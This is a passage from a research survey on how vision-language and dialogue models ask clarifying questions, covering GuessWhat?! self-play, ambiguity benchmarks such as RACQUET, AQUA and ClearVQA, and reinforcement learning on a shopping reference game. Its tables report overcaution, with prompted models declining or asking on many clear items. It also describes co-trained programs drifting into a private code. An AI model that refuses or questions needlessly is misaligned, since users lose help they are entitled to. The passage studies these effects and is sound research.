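These scores are outdated because they come from small networks trained on this one game before general-purpose VLMs existed. They are also poor evidence of how good the questions were, because the systems differed in how they guessed as well as in how they asked.

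### Whether the questions improved

Pang and Wang measured repetition as the share of games in which a questioner asked at least one question twice. The share was 93.5% for the first imitation-trained questioner, 96.5% for the one that Strub and colleagues rewarded for winning, 52.2% for the one trained by cooperative learning and 21.9% for Pang and Wang's own. Rewarding wins had raised the success rate by about 15 points without reducing repetition. Shekhar and colleagues noted that their questioner and the one trained by reinforcement learning had similar scores but used language very differently.

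Some of the repetition comes from the rules of these tests, which required the programs to ask eight questions in every game, including games that a person would have ended after three. The counts also vary between runs. Testoni and Bernardi (2021), in *The Interplay of Task Success and Dialogue Quality*, found repeats in 36.8% of the cooperative questioner's games, well below the 52.2% that Pang and Wang reported. Belief tracking still led to repeats in fewer games than either figure, but people repeated themselves in only 0.8% of games.

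Another measure is diversity, the share of the words learnable from the training games that a questioner used in the test games. People used 73%, the cooperative questioner 36% and the questioner rewarded for winning 13%. A small vocabulary is not always a fault, since Testoni and Bernardi found that common words were enough for many games, but the harder games needed rarer words. People had used at least one rare word, such as "feline", in a tenth of the test games. An imitation-trained program won 45% of these games, compared with 53% overall. In one of them, people asked whether the object was a pancake. The program asked about pizza instead, received a misleading "yes" and chose the wrong object.

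Testoni and Bernardi also tracked the imitation-trained program during training. Its language kept becoming more like people's long after its success rate stopped rising. Researchers usually keep the version with the highest success rate, so they may discard a later version that repeats itself less and uses more words.

Varied questions can still be useless, so Mazuecos and colleagues measured how many questions were effective, meaning that the answer ruled out at least one remaining candidate. In one of their examples, people played the game with a picture of seven cows and a wooden stick. The answer to "Is it a cow?" ruled out the stick, and the next three answers ruled out six of the cows. The fifth question, whether it was the first cow near them on the right, ruled out nothing because only one candidate was left, so four of the five questions were effective.

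In five-question games, the share of questions that were effective was 38.8% for the first imitation-trained questioner, 48.6% for the questioner rewarded for winning and 52.9% for Pang and Wang's. For people, it was 56.9%. By this measure, the questions improved along with the score. The figure for people is probably too low, because some of their questions ruled out things that MS COCO does not label. The measure also relies on the answering program to work out which candidates each answer removes, and that program is wrong about a fifth of the time.

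Unexpectedly, the same measure was higher in lost games than in won ones. For Pang and Wang's questioner, 51.0% of questions were effective in the games it won and 57.4% in the games it lost, and the other programs showed the same pattern. This may be because crowded pictures make games harder to win but give each question more candidates to rule out. The measure also sets a low bar, since it counts a question as effective even if it removes only one object out of fifteen. Such a question would have low expected information gain.

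The last question in the cow game described exactly one object, so a "yes" confirmed the guess. Mazuecos and colleagues found that people ended 26% of their games with such a question, while no program did so in more than 7% of its games. People won 95% of the games they ended this way and 80% of the others. The question itself may not explain the difference, because people may confirm more often when they are already nearly certain. A confirming question can still be useful when answers are sometimes wrong. *Looking for Confirmations* (Testoni and Bernardi, 2021) presents Confirm-it, a program that favours questions that would confirm its current guess. Its dialogues were more natural and more effective than those of the same program without this preference.

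Answerer in Questioner's Mind reports the clearest case of a score rising without better questions. In the version that scored 66.7%, the questioner had learned to predict answers from the human games. Lee and colleagues then trained it on the answering program's replies, including the mistakes. The score rose to 72.9% with five questions and 78.7% with ten, but they saw no significant improvement in the dialogues. The questioner had become better at interpreting this answerer. It still took its questions from human games about other pictures, and one dialogue included "A laptop?" followed by "Is it the shelf portion on the right?" and "Left side of green color?".

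### How two programs can develop a private code

When two programs learn a guessing game together, the meanings of their words can change, which researchers call language drift. Suppose a questioner has to find one of four cups by asking an answerer about it, and both programs earn a point when the questioner picks the right one. Early in training, the answerer happens to reply "no" to "Is it red?" when the cup is red. If the questioner learns to treat that "no" as a sign of a red cup, the pair will win as often as a pair that uses the words normally, so the reward doesn't push them back toward ordinary English. "Is it red?" could equally come to mean "Is it on the counter?", as long as both programs change together.

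Lee and colleagues make the same argument about GuessWhat?!. If the answerer swapped "yes" and "no", the pair could keep its score in self-play, but the questioner's score with a person would fall to nearly zero. They also cite other researchers' work in which two programs learned to describe simple images to each other and came to use a string of b's to mean a blue box.

Programs that use a private code can even do better at the game than people. Lee and colleagues describe a system, designed by Han and others, that divides the picture into three equal strips and uses "yes", "no" and "not applicable" to say which strip the object is in. Five replies can distinguish 3⁵ = 243 regions, and the system found the object 94.3% of the time. The designers chose this code in advance, but if two programs found it by themselves, they would be rewarded just as much for winning with it. A person who did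 not know the rule would answer "not applicable" only when a question made no sense, and the system would then look in the wrong strip.

Most of the questioners in the table had some protection against this. Strub and colleagues, Shukla and colleagues, and Pang and Wang all kept the answering program fixed during reinforcement learning, so "yes" kept the meaning the program had learned from human games. The cooperative questioner went back to human questions throughout its training.

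A questioner can still adapt to a fixed partner's weaknesses. People asked about colour in 15.5% of their questions and location in 40.0%. Mazuecos and colleagues found that the questioner rewarded for winning asked about colour in 0.1% of its questions and location in 74.8%. This makes sense because the answerer knows where the target is but cannot see the picture. A human partner can see that one cup is red and the other green, so rarely asking about colour would give up one of the easiest ways to tell objects apart.

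The guessing program's scores also support this. In the experiments by Shukla and colleagues, it picked the right object in 64.2% of games when it read people's conversations and in 65.8% when it read those of the best questioning program, even though a program had also supplied the answers. The difference is small, and both scores are well below the roughly 91% that people achieved when they held such conversations themselves. The trained questions suited the guessing program at least as well as human questions did, but this does not show that they would suit a person.

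### Open-ended questions and newer models

Allowing only three replies made GuessWhat?! easy to score, but people asking for an object, such as a cup, rarely talk this way. The 2023 dataset InViG moved to open-ended questions, which are closer to ordinary requests but make scores harder to compare, because the scores depend more on how much information the answerer gives.

Researchers have since tried general-purpose models on related games. *Using Game Play to Investigate Multimodal and Conversational Grounding* (2024) tests models including GPT-4o on a game in which two players each have a picture the other cannot see, and question each other to decide whether the pictures are the same. In GuessBench, from *When Seeing Is not Enough* (2025), a model asks yes-or-no questions to find a target picture among several. Both games involve comparing whole pictures, so the results do not show how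 well a current VLM would pick out one cow among seven in a GuessWhat?! picture.

### What self-play can measure

Self-play is most useful when researchers change one part of a system and keep the rest, because the result shows which part needs work. In their study of dialogue quality, Testoni and Bernardi gave a guesser trained by imitation conversations from different sources. The guesser found the object in 52.1% of games after its own system's questions and in 60.6% after conversations between people. When they kept the human questions but had the answering program reply to them, the score dropped by only 2.5 points, so most of the gap came from the questions. This kind of test is easy to repeat thousands of times.

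It cannot replace a human answerer, though. Lee and colleagues cite a result from GuessWhich, a related game in which training both programs together by reinforcement learning lowered the score with human partners.

GuessWhat?! also does not show whether asking works better than single-pass prediction on an ordinary request. The answerer gives no initial description, so a program that asks nothing has only the picture, and almost any sensible question will help. GuessWhich is closer to a real request because the questioner starts with a caption of the target picture and then asks ten questions. In self-play, Testoni and Bernardi found that the guesser's score stayed flat over the ten questions, whereas in GuessWhat?! it rose with every turn. The caption probably gave the guesser most of the information it could use.

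## Tests with labelled images: do models notice ambiguity and ask?

Unlike the answerer in GuessWhat?!, people who use a VLM usually start with an ordinary question, and the model has to notice for itself when the question could refer to several things. To test this, researchers label photograph-question pairs as clear or ambiguous, show a model one pair at a time, and classify its responses, usually with another language model.

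One item from RACQUET, the dataset by Testoni and colleagues, pairs a photograph of one blue bus and two red ones with the question "What color is the bus?" A model can answer for just one bus, with or without saying which. It can also list the colour of each, abstain (decline to answer), or ask which bus the person means.

Datasets group these responses in different ways. AbstainEQA, the dataset in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, counts a clarification question as abstaining but treats a list of answers as a failure to abstain. Jang and Kim (2026), in *AQUA*, a dataset with four levels of ambiguity, expect a list when two or three objects stand out and a question when five or more do. Under these rules, the responses to the bus question would score as follows:

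| Response | RACQUET | AbstainEQA | AQUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bus is red." | Ignores the ambiguity | Wrong | Wrong |
| "The bus in the middle is blue." | Hints at the ambiguity | Wrong | Wrong |
| A list of all three colours | Acknowledges the ambiguity | Wrong | Right |
| "I can't tell which bus you mean." | Acknowledges the ambiguity | Right | Wrong |
| "Which bus are you talking about?" | Acknowledges the ambiguity | Right | Wrong |

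The list gives the person an answer in one turn, while the question requires them to reply first. If the model declines without asking a question, the person has to work out what to add. Listing only suits requests for information. To do the equivalent, a robot asked to fetch a cup would have to bring all four.

### Which bus a model picks

RACQUET has 500 main questions about 373 MS COCO photographs, which one researcher wrote and the others checked. Each question asks about a simple visible property of one object in a photograph that shows several of that kind, up to ten. The writer avoided questions that would have the same answer whichever object was meant. As a rule, the largest of these objects could be no more than 50% bigger than the next largest, because if one bus filled the picture, it would be reasonable to describe that bus.

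Four people who did not know the aim of the study each answered 25 of these questions. They acknowledged the ambiguity in 91% of their responses, asking a question as often as they gave a list. They also answered 25 clear questions about the same photographs, and for those they just described the one thing asked about.

Testoni and colleagues then tested eight models, all now old. GPT-4o did best, acknowledging the ambiguity 43.3% of the time. The LLaVA models and Qwen-VL-Chat answered about one object, without hinting at the others, in more than 79% of cases. When models did acknowledge the ambiguity, they always listed the possibilities instead of asking which object was meant. Adding "Let me know if you need further information to answer the question" to the prompt helped GPT-4o and LLaVA but made Molmo 7B-D worse. Even with this addition, the models asked very few questions.

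Some of these failures came after the model had identified more than one candidate. When Testoni and colleagues told GPT-4o to reason step by step, it mentioned several candidates in 69% of its responses. Yet none of the three models tested this way acknowledged the ambiguity in more than 16.1% of its final answers. In a photograph of three aeroplanes, GPT-4o identified the colour of each tail, then answered for the plane in the centre because it was the most prominent.

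When they committed to one object, three of the models picked the largest or the most central one 76% to 78% of the time, compared with 45% to 52% for a random choice. Small differences in prominence seem to have been enough for a model to pick one object. The researchers also generated 45 pictures of two people of similar size, equally far from the centre, and asked "What is the person wearing?" GPT-4o and Molmo 7B-D acknowledged the ambiguity in all but one case.

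Testoni and colleagues used the same 45 pictures to test for social stereotypes. The two people in each picture differ in gender, ethnicity or disability, and the 240 questions add an adjective, as in "What is the assertive person wearing?" Nothing in the picture shows who is assertive. GPT-4o and Molmo now usually described only one person, in most cases the one a stereotype would suggest, such as a man for "assertive" or a wheelchair user for "heroic". LLaVA-34B also gave mostly stereotypical answers. Only Molmo came close to an even split, and only on gender. The pictures had not changed, so the adjective must have caused the shift. The researchers did not ask people these questions, so the results do not show whether people would do better.

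### Declining to answer questions about a home

AbstainEQA uses video from inside homes and pairs 1,636 questions that a model should decline to answer with 1,636 that it can answer. Annotators wrote the questions to decline by changing clear ones, for example from "What is the white object on the wall above the TV?" to "What is the object on the wall?" Such questions are common in practice. When 50 people wrote 500 questions about home videos, nobody could reliably answer 32.4% of them from the video.

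Referential ambiguity is one of five reasons for declining in this dataset, and models did especially badly on it:

| Model | Declined, all reasons | Declined, referential ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.04% | 0.00% |
| GPT-5 | 22.19% | 3.66% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 27.32% | 5.13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.61% | 10.62% |
| GPT-4o | 32.09% | 5.86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.79% | 4.40% |
| People | 91.17% | 88.55% |

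Every model did best on questions whose answer was not in the video, such as who put a vase on the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro's largest advantage over GPT-4o, the next best model overall, was on questions with a false assumption, such as one about a teddy bear that isn't on the bed. It declined 39.7% of these, compared with 10.9% for GPT-4o. AbstainEQA may score referential questions too harshly. GPT-4o scored 43.3% on RACQUET and 5.86% on AbstainEQA's referential questions, but all its successes on RACQUET were lists, which AbstainEQA counts as failures.

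Ambiguous questions also disrupted the search for an answer. In one version of the test, a program had to explore the home before answering. It reached the right place in 77% of searches for clear questions and 61% for questions it should have declined to answer, although the target objects were the same.

### Teaching models to ask or list

Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*, built the ClearVQA dataset by having GPT-4 remove or blur a detail in clear questions from existing datasets. For example, "What color is the bus in the middle?" might become "What color is the bus?" GPT-4 also wrote a matching clarification question, such as "Are you asking about the bus in the middle?" ClearVQA has 17,334 training items and 4,025 test items. Nearly half the test items have an unclear referent, and the rest have a vague purpose or a misspelled word.

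Jian and colleagues trained two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 in two stages. They first used supervised fine-tuning, in which the models learned to imitate clarification questions for the blurred items and direct answers for the clear ones. They then used direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely. The better response was the clarification question for an ambiguous item and the answer for a clear one.

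GPT-4 played the user and replied "yes" if the model's question matched the reference clarification question and "no" otherwise, so the model had to guess the user's meaning before asking. When the larger model could ask up to three questions, its accuracy on ambiguous items was 37.9%, compared with 31.6% when it had to answer immediately. Its accuracy was 33.3% when it received a caption of the image instead of the exchange, so most of the gain came from finding out what the user meant.

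ClearVQA labels many clear questions as ambiguous. In *AMBISTEER*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) had an annotator recheck 1,928 of its referential questions against the pictures. The annotator judged 51.6% ambiguous, 32.8% clear, and the rest uncertain or of poor quality. A model that answers one of the clear questions directly is right to do so, but ClearVQA counts the answer as a missed chance to ask.

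Jang and Kim wanted models to choose between several responses. Applied to buses, their four levels work like this:

- **Level 0:** The question names the object clearly, as in "What color is the bus in the middle?" The model should answer.
- **Level 1:** The question is "What color is this?" and one bus dominates the picture. The model should say what "this" refers to and then answer.
- **Level 2:** Two or three buses stand out. The model should give the colour of each.
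- **Level 3:** Five or more objects stand out, as in a bus depot. The model should ask.

To sort the photographs, Jang and Kim scored each object's prominence, with 70% of the weight on its size and 30% on its position relative to the centre. GPT-5 then wrote the questions and answers. Half of the 7,200 items are for testing, and two people approved each of those. The table gives the share of items at each level on which a model responded in the expected way:

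| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5, told about the four strategies | 94.6% | 59.0% | 10.7% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, told about the four strategies | 99.1% | 8.0% | 10.7% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, supervised fine-tuning | 99.6% | 92.2% | 61.3% | 82.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with reinforcement learning added | 99.6% | 77.0% | 82.2% | 86.3% |

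The reinforcement learning stage used only 60 examples. A response earned 1 point for the right strategy, 0.7 if it also contained a factual error, and nothing for the wrong strategy. The trained model was much smaller than GPT-5 but far better at choosing a strategy. However, only 81% of its responses were faithful to the image, compared with 98% or more for GPT-5.

Level 1 scores are low partly because of how models phrase their answers. A model that says "It's blue" about the only prominent bus has understood the question, but its response counts as the Level 0 strategy because it doesn't say what "this" refers to.

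### Context that is missing from the picture

Sometimes the person's words and the picture are both clear, but the answer depends on something outside the picture. Whether a bus is on the correct side of the road, for example, depends on the country. A clarifying question can supply that missing information, even though the reference is not ambiguous because it is clear which bus is meant. In *Clarify or Answer*, Cao, Wen and Wang (2026) collected 266 such items and 266 for comparison that needed no question.

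The system has a controller that decides whether to ask, a second model that writes the question, and a third that gives the final answer. The controller learns from labelled examples. The question writer learns by reinforcement learning, with separate rewards for keeping the question short and well formed, asking about the missing kind of fact, not repeating the user's words, and resembling a question approved by people. It also gets half a point if the reply changes the final answer, whether or not the new answer is correct.

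In a small sample that Cao and colleagues checked by hand, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was correct 31.6% of the time with plain prompting and 47.4% with the full system. They also tested the system on ClearVQA without training it on that dataset, and accuracy rose from 8.3% to 34.5%. A version that always asked reached 20.5%, and one with a perfect controller reached 41.8%.

### Changing a model's activations

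AmbiSteer, the system by Riedler and colleagues, leaves the trained model as it is and changes its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, while it writes a response. The researchers gave each model pairs of responses to the same picture and question. One response in each pair asked or listed, and the other committed to one object. The average difference between the activations for the two kinds of response gives a steering vector v for each layer. During use, the program changes the activations h to

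h′ = h + αv

A positive α makes the model more likely to ask or list, and a negative α makes it less likely. Steering with the vector alone had little effect. Qwen3-VL-8B asked on 3% of ambiguous ClearVQA items with steering alone, 44% with only an instruction to ask if the question was ambiguous, and 92% with both.

The combination also produced many questions and lists on clear items. AmbiSteer therefore adds a simple classifier that predicts from Qwen3-VL's activations whether an item is ambiguous. The program then steers the model toward asking or listing if the classifier predicts ambiguity, and away from both otherwise. Across three models of about 8 billion parameters each, this raised the share of items with an appropriate response from 59.0% to 77.0%.

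Riedler and colleagues published this in November 2026 but tested only these small open models. No study in this section tested a large commercial model released in the second half of 2026. The GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 results are for models that have since been replaced.

### Needless questions on clear items

A model that always asked would score perfectly on ambiguous items, so scores on clear items matter just as much. The table gives both. Where a study reported only precision and recall, the score on clear items is calculated from them, which is possible because the tests had equal numbers of clear and ambiguous items.

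| System | Response counted | Ambiguous items | Clear items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, told to ask if unsure (Jian and colleagues) | Asks | 44% | 19% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, trained on ClearVQA (Jian and colleagues) | Asks | 54% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, told it may need to abstain (AbstainEQA) | Declines or asks | 76% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained on AQUA (Jang and Kim) | Asks at Level 3; anything but a direct answer at Level 0 | 86% | under 1% |
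| Trained controller, own dataset (Cao and colleagues) | Asks | 83% | 43% |
| Trained controller, ClearVQA (Cao and colleagues) | Asks | 81% | 75% |
| Instruction and steering (Riedler and colleagues) | Asks or lists | 86% | 66% |
| AmbiSteer (Riedler and colleagues) | Asks or lists | 74% | 17% |

Instructions mostly made models more cautious about all questions, including clear ones. Without an instruction, Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined to answer only 9% of the clear questions in AbstainEQA. The controller from *Clarify or Answer* hardly distinguished clear from ambiguous items on ClearVQA, so its choice of when to ask probably does not explain most of the system's lead over always asking.

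The best figures are for AQUA, but a model could learn when to ask from the wording of its questions alone. Level 0 questions had to avoid words such as "this" and "it", while the other levels had to include them. Riedler and colleagues trained a classifier on the questions without the pictures, and it separated AQUA's ambiguous items from its clear ones 83.7% of the time, compared with 59.2% for ClearVQA. AbstainEQA has the same weakness. A version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained to decline AbstainEQA's ambiguous questions found 83.3% of them, and it found just as many when the researchers replaced the pictures with random ones. A stricter test would ask "What color is the bus?" about a photograph with three buses and again about one with a single bus.

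### Whether small ambiguities deserve a question

Jang and Kim object to training a model to ask whenever a question is ambiguous, as ClearVQA does. People often work out what the speaker means or mention the few possibilities instead of asking. Asking about every small ambiguity would waste time, as it would with the white cup that was 97% likely to be the right one.

AQUA's levels handle the easy part of this objection well. Jang and Kim had three people choose a strategy for each of 200 items, and the majority choice matched the label on 98 of the 100 items where the model should simply answer. At Levels 2 and 3, it matched on only 32 of 50 items per level. With three or four plausible objects, some people preferred a list and others a question. The trained model matched the labels at these levels more often than the majority choice did, so it learned, in part, where AQUA draws the line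 between listing and asking.

The levels also don't reflect how much harm a mistake could do. A question about the colour of one of three buses and a question about the dose on one of three medicine boxes would both be Level 2. Answering with a list is harmless for the buses, but someone who reads the wrong line in a list of doses could be hurt.

### What a single turn leaves out

Most of these scores depend on the kind of response a model gives, and a response of the right kind can still be useless. A test that only checks for a question can accept both "Which bus are you talking about?" and "Could you tell me more?", although the second may not lead the user to identify the bus. Similarly, a response can list the possibilities but get facts about them wrong. Riedler and colleagues had a person check AmbiSteer's responses to 50 ambiguous AQUA items for each of three models. Per model, between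 26 and 31 responses listed the possibilities and described them correctly, and another 9 to 16 listed them but got facts wrong.

Adding a turn after the model's question can show whether the model uses the answer. Jang and Kim took 100 Level 3 items and had GPT-5 write a hint for each, for example that the person in question has the red umbrella. With the hint, their two trained models answered 80% and 73% of the items correctly. But GPT-5 wrote the hints from the items themselves, so a poor question got as useful a hint as a precise one, and the test measures only how well a model uses an answer.

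In *Clarify or Answer*, the reply depends on the question, but GPT-4o plays the user and makes up a plausible reply from the picture. If the model asks which country the photograph shows, the reply may name a country that leads to the wrong answer. The user in ClearVQA has a fixed meaning in mind but can say only yes or no. None of these tests measures how far each question narrows the candidate set. This is easier to measure in the SIMMC reference game, where the right number of questions is known.

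## A reference game in which the right number of questions is known

SIMMC 2.0 is a collection of conversations between a customer and an assistant who are looking at the same scene in a shop. Its successor, SIMMC 2.1, adds a list of the objects that each ambiguous phrase could refer to. Khebour and Krishnaswamy turned these lists into a game in which they can calculate how many questions each request needs. This lets them test whether a model asks questions at all and whether it stops too early or too late.

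### The shopping dialogues

*SIMMC 2.0* (Kottur, Moon and colleagues, 2021) contains 11,244 dialogues about clothes and furniture. A simulator arranged objects in computer-rendered shops and generated each conversation, which people then rewrote in their own words. The scenes contain 19.7 objects on average, so a customer may ask "What's the price on the blue one?" when several blue things are in view. Labels mark the requests after which the assistant should ask which object the customer means.

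A model can predict most of these labels without seeing the shop. In *Exploring Multi-Modal Representations for Ambiguity Detection & Coreference Resolution*, Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and colleagues (2022) gave a language model only the customer's latest sentence. It labelled 91.9% of requests correctly, compared with about half for random guessing. Clear requests were longer (18.7 words on average, compared with 13.9) and contained more adjectives and phrases about location. A high score on the label alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has detected more than one matching item in the shop.

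For SIMMC 2.1, Kottur, Moon and colleagues (2023) had people mark every object that an ambiguous phrase could refer to and reword phrases that were not ambiguous enough (*Overview of Situated and Interactive Multimodal Conversations (SIMMC) 2.1 Track*). This produced candidate lists for about 6,500 requests, with an average of 5.6 objects per list.

### The rules of the game

Each game starts with one customer request. The model receives the conversation so far and a numbered list of candidates with each one's brand, price, customer rating, size, available sizes and position, but not the picture. It can name a candidate, which ends the game, or ask about one of eleven attributes. Five are the listed properties other than position, two are which half of the scene the object is in (left or right, top or bottom), and four are whether another candidate is to its left, to its right, above it or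 below it.

A scripted customer answers truthfully and volunteers no other information. As with the four cups, the model gains 1 point for choosing the right object, loses 1 for a wrong one and loses 0.1 for each question. It can ask at most three questions. It also loses 0.1 points for a repeated or unintelligible question, which gives it no information.

In one game, the customer asks "How highly rated is that one?" about one of seven listed garments. The best first question is which sizes are available, because the seven garments have six different answers. Its expected information gain is 2.5 bits of the 2.8 needed to identify the garment. The reply, "M", leaves two garments with the same brand, price, size and rating. Asking whether the garment is on the left or the right then identifies it.

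To find the right number of questions, Khebour and Krishnaswamy ran every game with a program that is given the referent and keeps an exact record of the remaining candidates. It repeatedly asks about the attribute that best divides them, until only the referent is left. Of the 2,483 test games, 1,701 need no question, 550 need one, 184 need two and 48 need three or more. The last group includes 12 games that no set of questions can settle. Because the program chooses each question without planning later ones, a different order might occasionally take fewer questions.

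A good player should nearly always ask while more than one candidate remains, according to the earlier stopping rule. Even with two left, a question that separates them raises the expected reward from 0 to 0.9. A player that always found the referent with as many questions as the all-knowing questioner would average a reward of about 0.957.

### What the untrained model asked about

Khebour and Krishnaswamy tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model from 2024. They told it that it was a shopping assistant and asked it to respond to the customer, but did not say that it had to identify an object. It asked a question in 51.9% of the games that needed none, and asked nothing in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. It found the right object 78.2% of the time and scored 0.486. When told to answer immediately, it found the right object 79.2% of the time and scored 0.584.

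Few of the model's questions were about what the customer meant. In a smaller set of development games, 368 of its first replies counted as questions. Of these, 234 were offers such as "Is there anything else you need help with?", and only 6 asked which object the customer meant. The scoring program counted any reply that ended in a question mark as a question, so a polite offer to help lowered the score by 0.1. The low score therefore reflects the model's habit of offering help like a shop assistant more than its ability to ask clarification questions.

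Direct instructions worked better. When told to ask exactly one question per game, the model reached 89.2% accuracy and earned 0.684, even though about two thirds of those questions were unnecessary. When it asked only if its confidence in its best candidate was below 60%, it never asked in a clear game, but it also failed to ask in 40% of the ambiguous ones and earned 0.646.

### Imitating the all-knowing questioner

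The most direct way to train the model is to show it what the all-knowing questioner did at each turn. Khebour and Krishnaswamy used supervised fine-tuning on 11,035 real games and 18,600 extra ones. They added the extra games because only 162 of the original training games needed exactly three questions, and made them by shortening the candidate lists of real requests and choosing new referents.

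The trained model asked in every ambiguous game and in no clear one. It stopped after the right number of questions in 98.1% of games and earned 0.938, close to the 0.957 limit. Asking also greatly improved accuracy. In games that needed two questions, the imitation-trained model was right 95.1% of the time, compared with 20.1% for the untrained model that answered immediately. Some of that difference may come from training in general, but a model cannot learn from training which of several equally likely objects a customer has in mind.

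A version trained on only 150 games learned almost perfectly when to start asking questions, but it was right in only 33% of a sample of games that needed two or more. Training on all the real games raised this figure to 71%, and adding the extra games raised it to 88%.

Imitation requires the right decision for every turn of every training game, which is available only because the researchers built the game. It also treats an unnecessary question and a wrong answer as equally bad, since both depart from the example. The model would ask just as often if the penalty for each question were ten times as large.

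### Giving a question credit for a later success

Reinforcement learning needs only the final score of each game, but it has to assign credit for that score to individual turns. A question lowers the score by 0.1 immediately, and its benefit comes later, when the model names the right object. With two candidates left, a model that maximized only its immediate reward would guess, because a guess loses nothing on average.

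Khebour and Krishnaswamy compared three ways to handle this, all starting from the imitation-trained model. The first was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics problems. The model plays each training game four times, and the training procedure compares each score r with the other scores in the group:

advantage = (r − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

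As in GuessWhat?!, a positive value makes every word the model wrote in that game more likely and a negative value makes them all less likely, so useful and useless questions get the same credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, argues that this becomes a serious problem in tasks with a hundred turns. The shopping game normally has at most four, so the number of turns can't fully explain what went wrong.

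The formula has a weakness in this game. Suppose two candidates are left after the first question. In three of the four games, the model asks again and names the right object, for a score of 0.8. In the fourth, it guesses. A right guess scores 0.9 and has an advantage of +1.73, while a wrong guess scores −1.1 and has an advantage of −1.73. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a gain of 0.1 count as much as a loss of 1.9. Because the guess is right half the time, the formula does not discourage guessing on average, even though guessing earns 0.9 less than asking. It does discourage guessing when more games in the group end in guesses, or when more candidates are left.

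GRPO also learns nothing from a group of games with equal scores, and such groups are common when the model already plays well. Four of the five GRPO runs ended at about the same reward as the imitation-trained model. The fifth stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training games. By the end, it answered after one question in 84% of the games that needed more, and earned a reward of 0.881. The study doesn't test whether the weakness in the formula caused this. The GRPO results are less certain than the others because the figures for the development games imply that one run never asked a question in those games, although every run asked questions in the test games.

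The second method was *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024). It trains a critic, a second model that estimates how much reward will follow from a whole utterance. If a question will leave only one candidate, the critic should value it at −0.1 plus the 1 point that the next turn will earn. The model that writes the utterances then learns to produce ones that the critic values highly, so a good question can receive credit even if the model later makes a mistake. In Twenty Questions, Zhou and colleagues found that ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000 practice games to reach a score that took an older method more than 100,000.

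The results depend on the critic's estimates, which were apparently not accurate enough in the shopping game. Khebour and Krishnaswamy also let the critic choose between asking and answering. The ArCHer runs earned 0.918 on average, less than the starting model. They were still improving when training ended, so longer training might have improved the result.

### Training only the decision to ask

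The third method is the researchers' own, BACE (Belief-Aware Critic with Epistemic tracking). It freezes the imitation-trained model, so training cannot make its questions worse. At each turn:

1. The frozen model writes one possible question and one possible answer.
2. An ordinary program uses the customer's replies to work out which candidates remain.
3. A trained chooser estimates the reward from asking and from answering, using the text and facts such as the number of remaining candidates.
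4. BACE uses whichever has the higher estimate.

The chooser first learned how much asking a question affects the score. At every turn of 150 training games, the researchers copied the game and played both options, answering in one copy and asking before answering in the other. The difference in score measured the benefit of asking at that turn. The chooser then trained on about 11,000 more games with reinforcement learning.

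BACE earned an average reward of 0.940, and its five runs made almost identical decisions. The table gives each method's average reward and the share of games in which it answered after the right number of questions.

| Method | Reward | One question needed | Two needed | Three or more needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.486 | 15.5% | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| Imitation | 0.938 | 97.8% | 89.1% | 66.7% |
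| GRPO | 0.926 | 99.2% | 70.2% | 35.0% |
| ArCHer | 0.918 | 98.5% | 64.7% | 34.2% |
| BACE | 0.940 | 97.8% | 85.3% | 83.3% |

BACE's lead over imitation is very small. In the last column, BACE stopped at the right time with the right object in 27 of only 48 games, compared with 23 for imitation. In games that needed two questions, imitation did this in one more game than BACE.

A test with a weaker writer is a better argument for BACE. Trained on real games only, the imitation model received a reward of 0.908 by itself and 0.945 with a BACE chooser, the highest in the study. This version asked more questions than necessary, but the penalty for an extra question is much smaller than for a wrong answer.

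### Why several runs stopped one question early

GRPO and ArCHer usually failed by answering while two or more candidates remained. Their questions removed slightly more uncertainty on average (1.59 and 1.57 bits) than those of the imitation-trained model (1.54) or BACE (1.50).

In one game, a customer asked for the sizes of two jackets, and the list had eight candidates, five of them the same jacket in different places. All four trained methods asked about the brand, which left five candidates, and then which half of the scene the jacket was in, left or right, which left two. The imitation-trained model and BACE then asked whether it was at the top or the bottom and chose correctly, while GRPO and ArCHer guessed between the two and chose the wrong one.

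The mix of training games probably contributed. Only about 9% of the games used for reinforcement learning needed two or more questions, while about 24% needed exactly one. Answering after the first reply is correct in one-question games, and a model that learns to do this more readily may also do it in longer games. GRPO and ArCHer did get slightly better at games that needed one question while getting worse at the others.

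BACE's chooser received the number of remaining candidates from a program, while GRPO and ArCHer had to work out from the conversation which candidates were left. More than 99% of the chooser's decisions followed one rule, to ask while more than one candidate remained. When the researchers gave a trained chooser facts calculated as if no candidate had been ruled out, it kept asking in many cases where only one was left. The same rule written by hand would probably have got the same score. The comparison therefore shows that keeping track of the candidates is valuable, but not that BACE is a better way to learn from rewards. BACE also used about 18 hours of computing on one processor per run, compared with 3.5 for GRPO and 5 for ArCHer.

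Freezing the question writer leaves little room for improvement, because the chooser can only select from a fixed model's outputs. Zhou and colleagues had pointed out this limitation in an earlier system. In one game with 39 candidates, BACE asked about the left or right half, then the top or bottom half, and then left or right again. The third question revealed nothing, and BACE guessed wrongly with ten candidates left. BACE was right to ask a third question, but its chooser could not write a better one. The imitation-trained model solved the same game by asking about customer ratings and available sizes.

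### Rewarding each question directly

Other researchers give each question its own reward. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use a frozen language model to measure how much the user's reply helps:

gain = log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | conversation without the reply)

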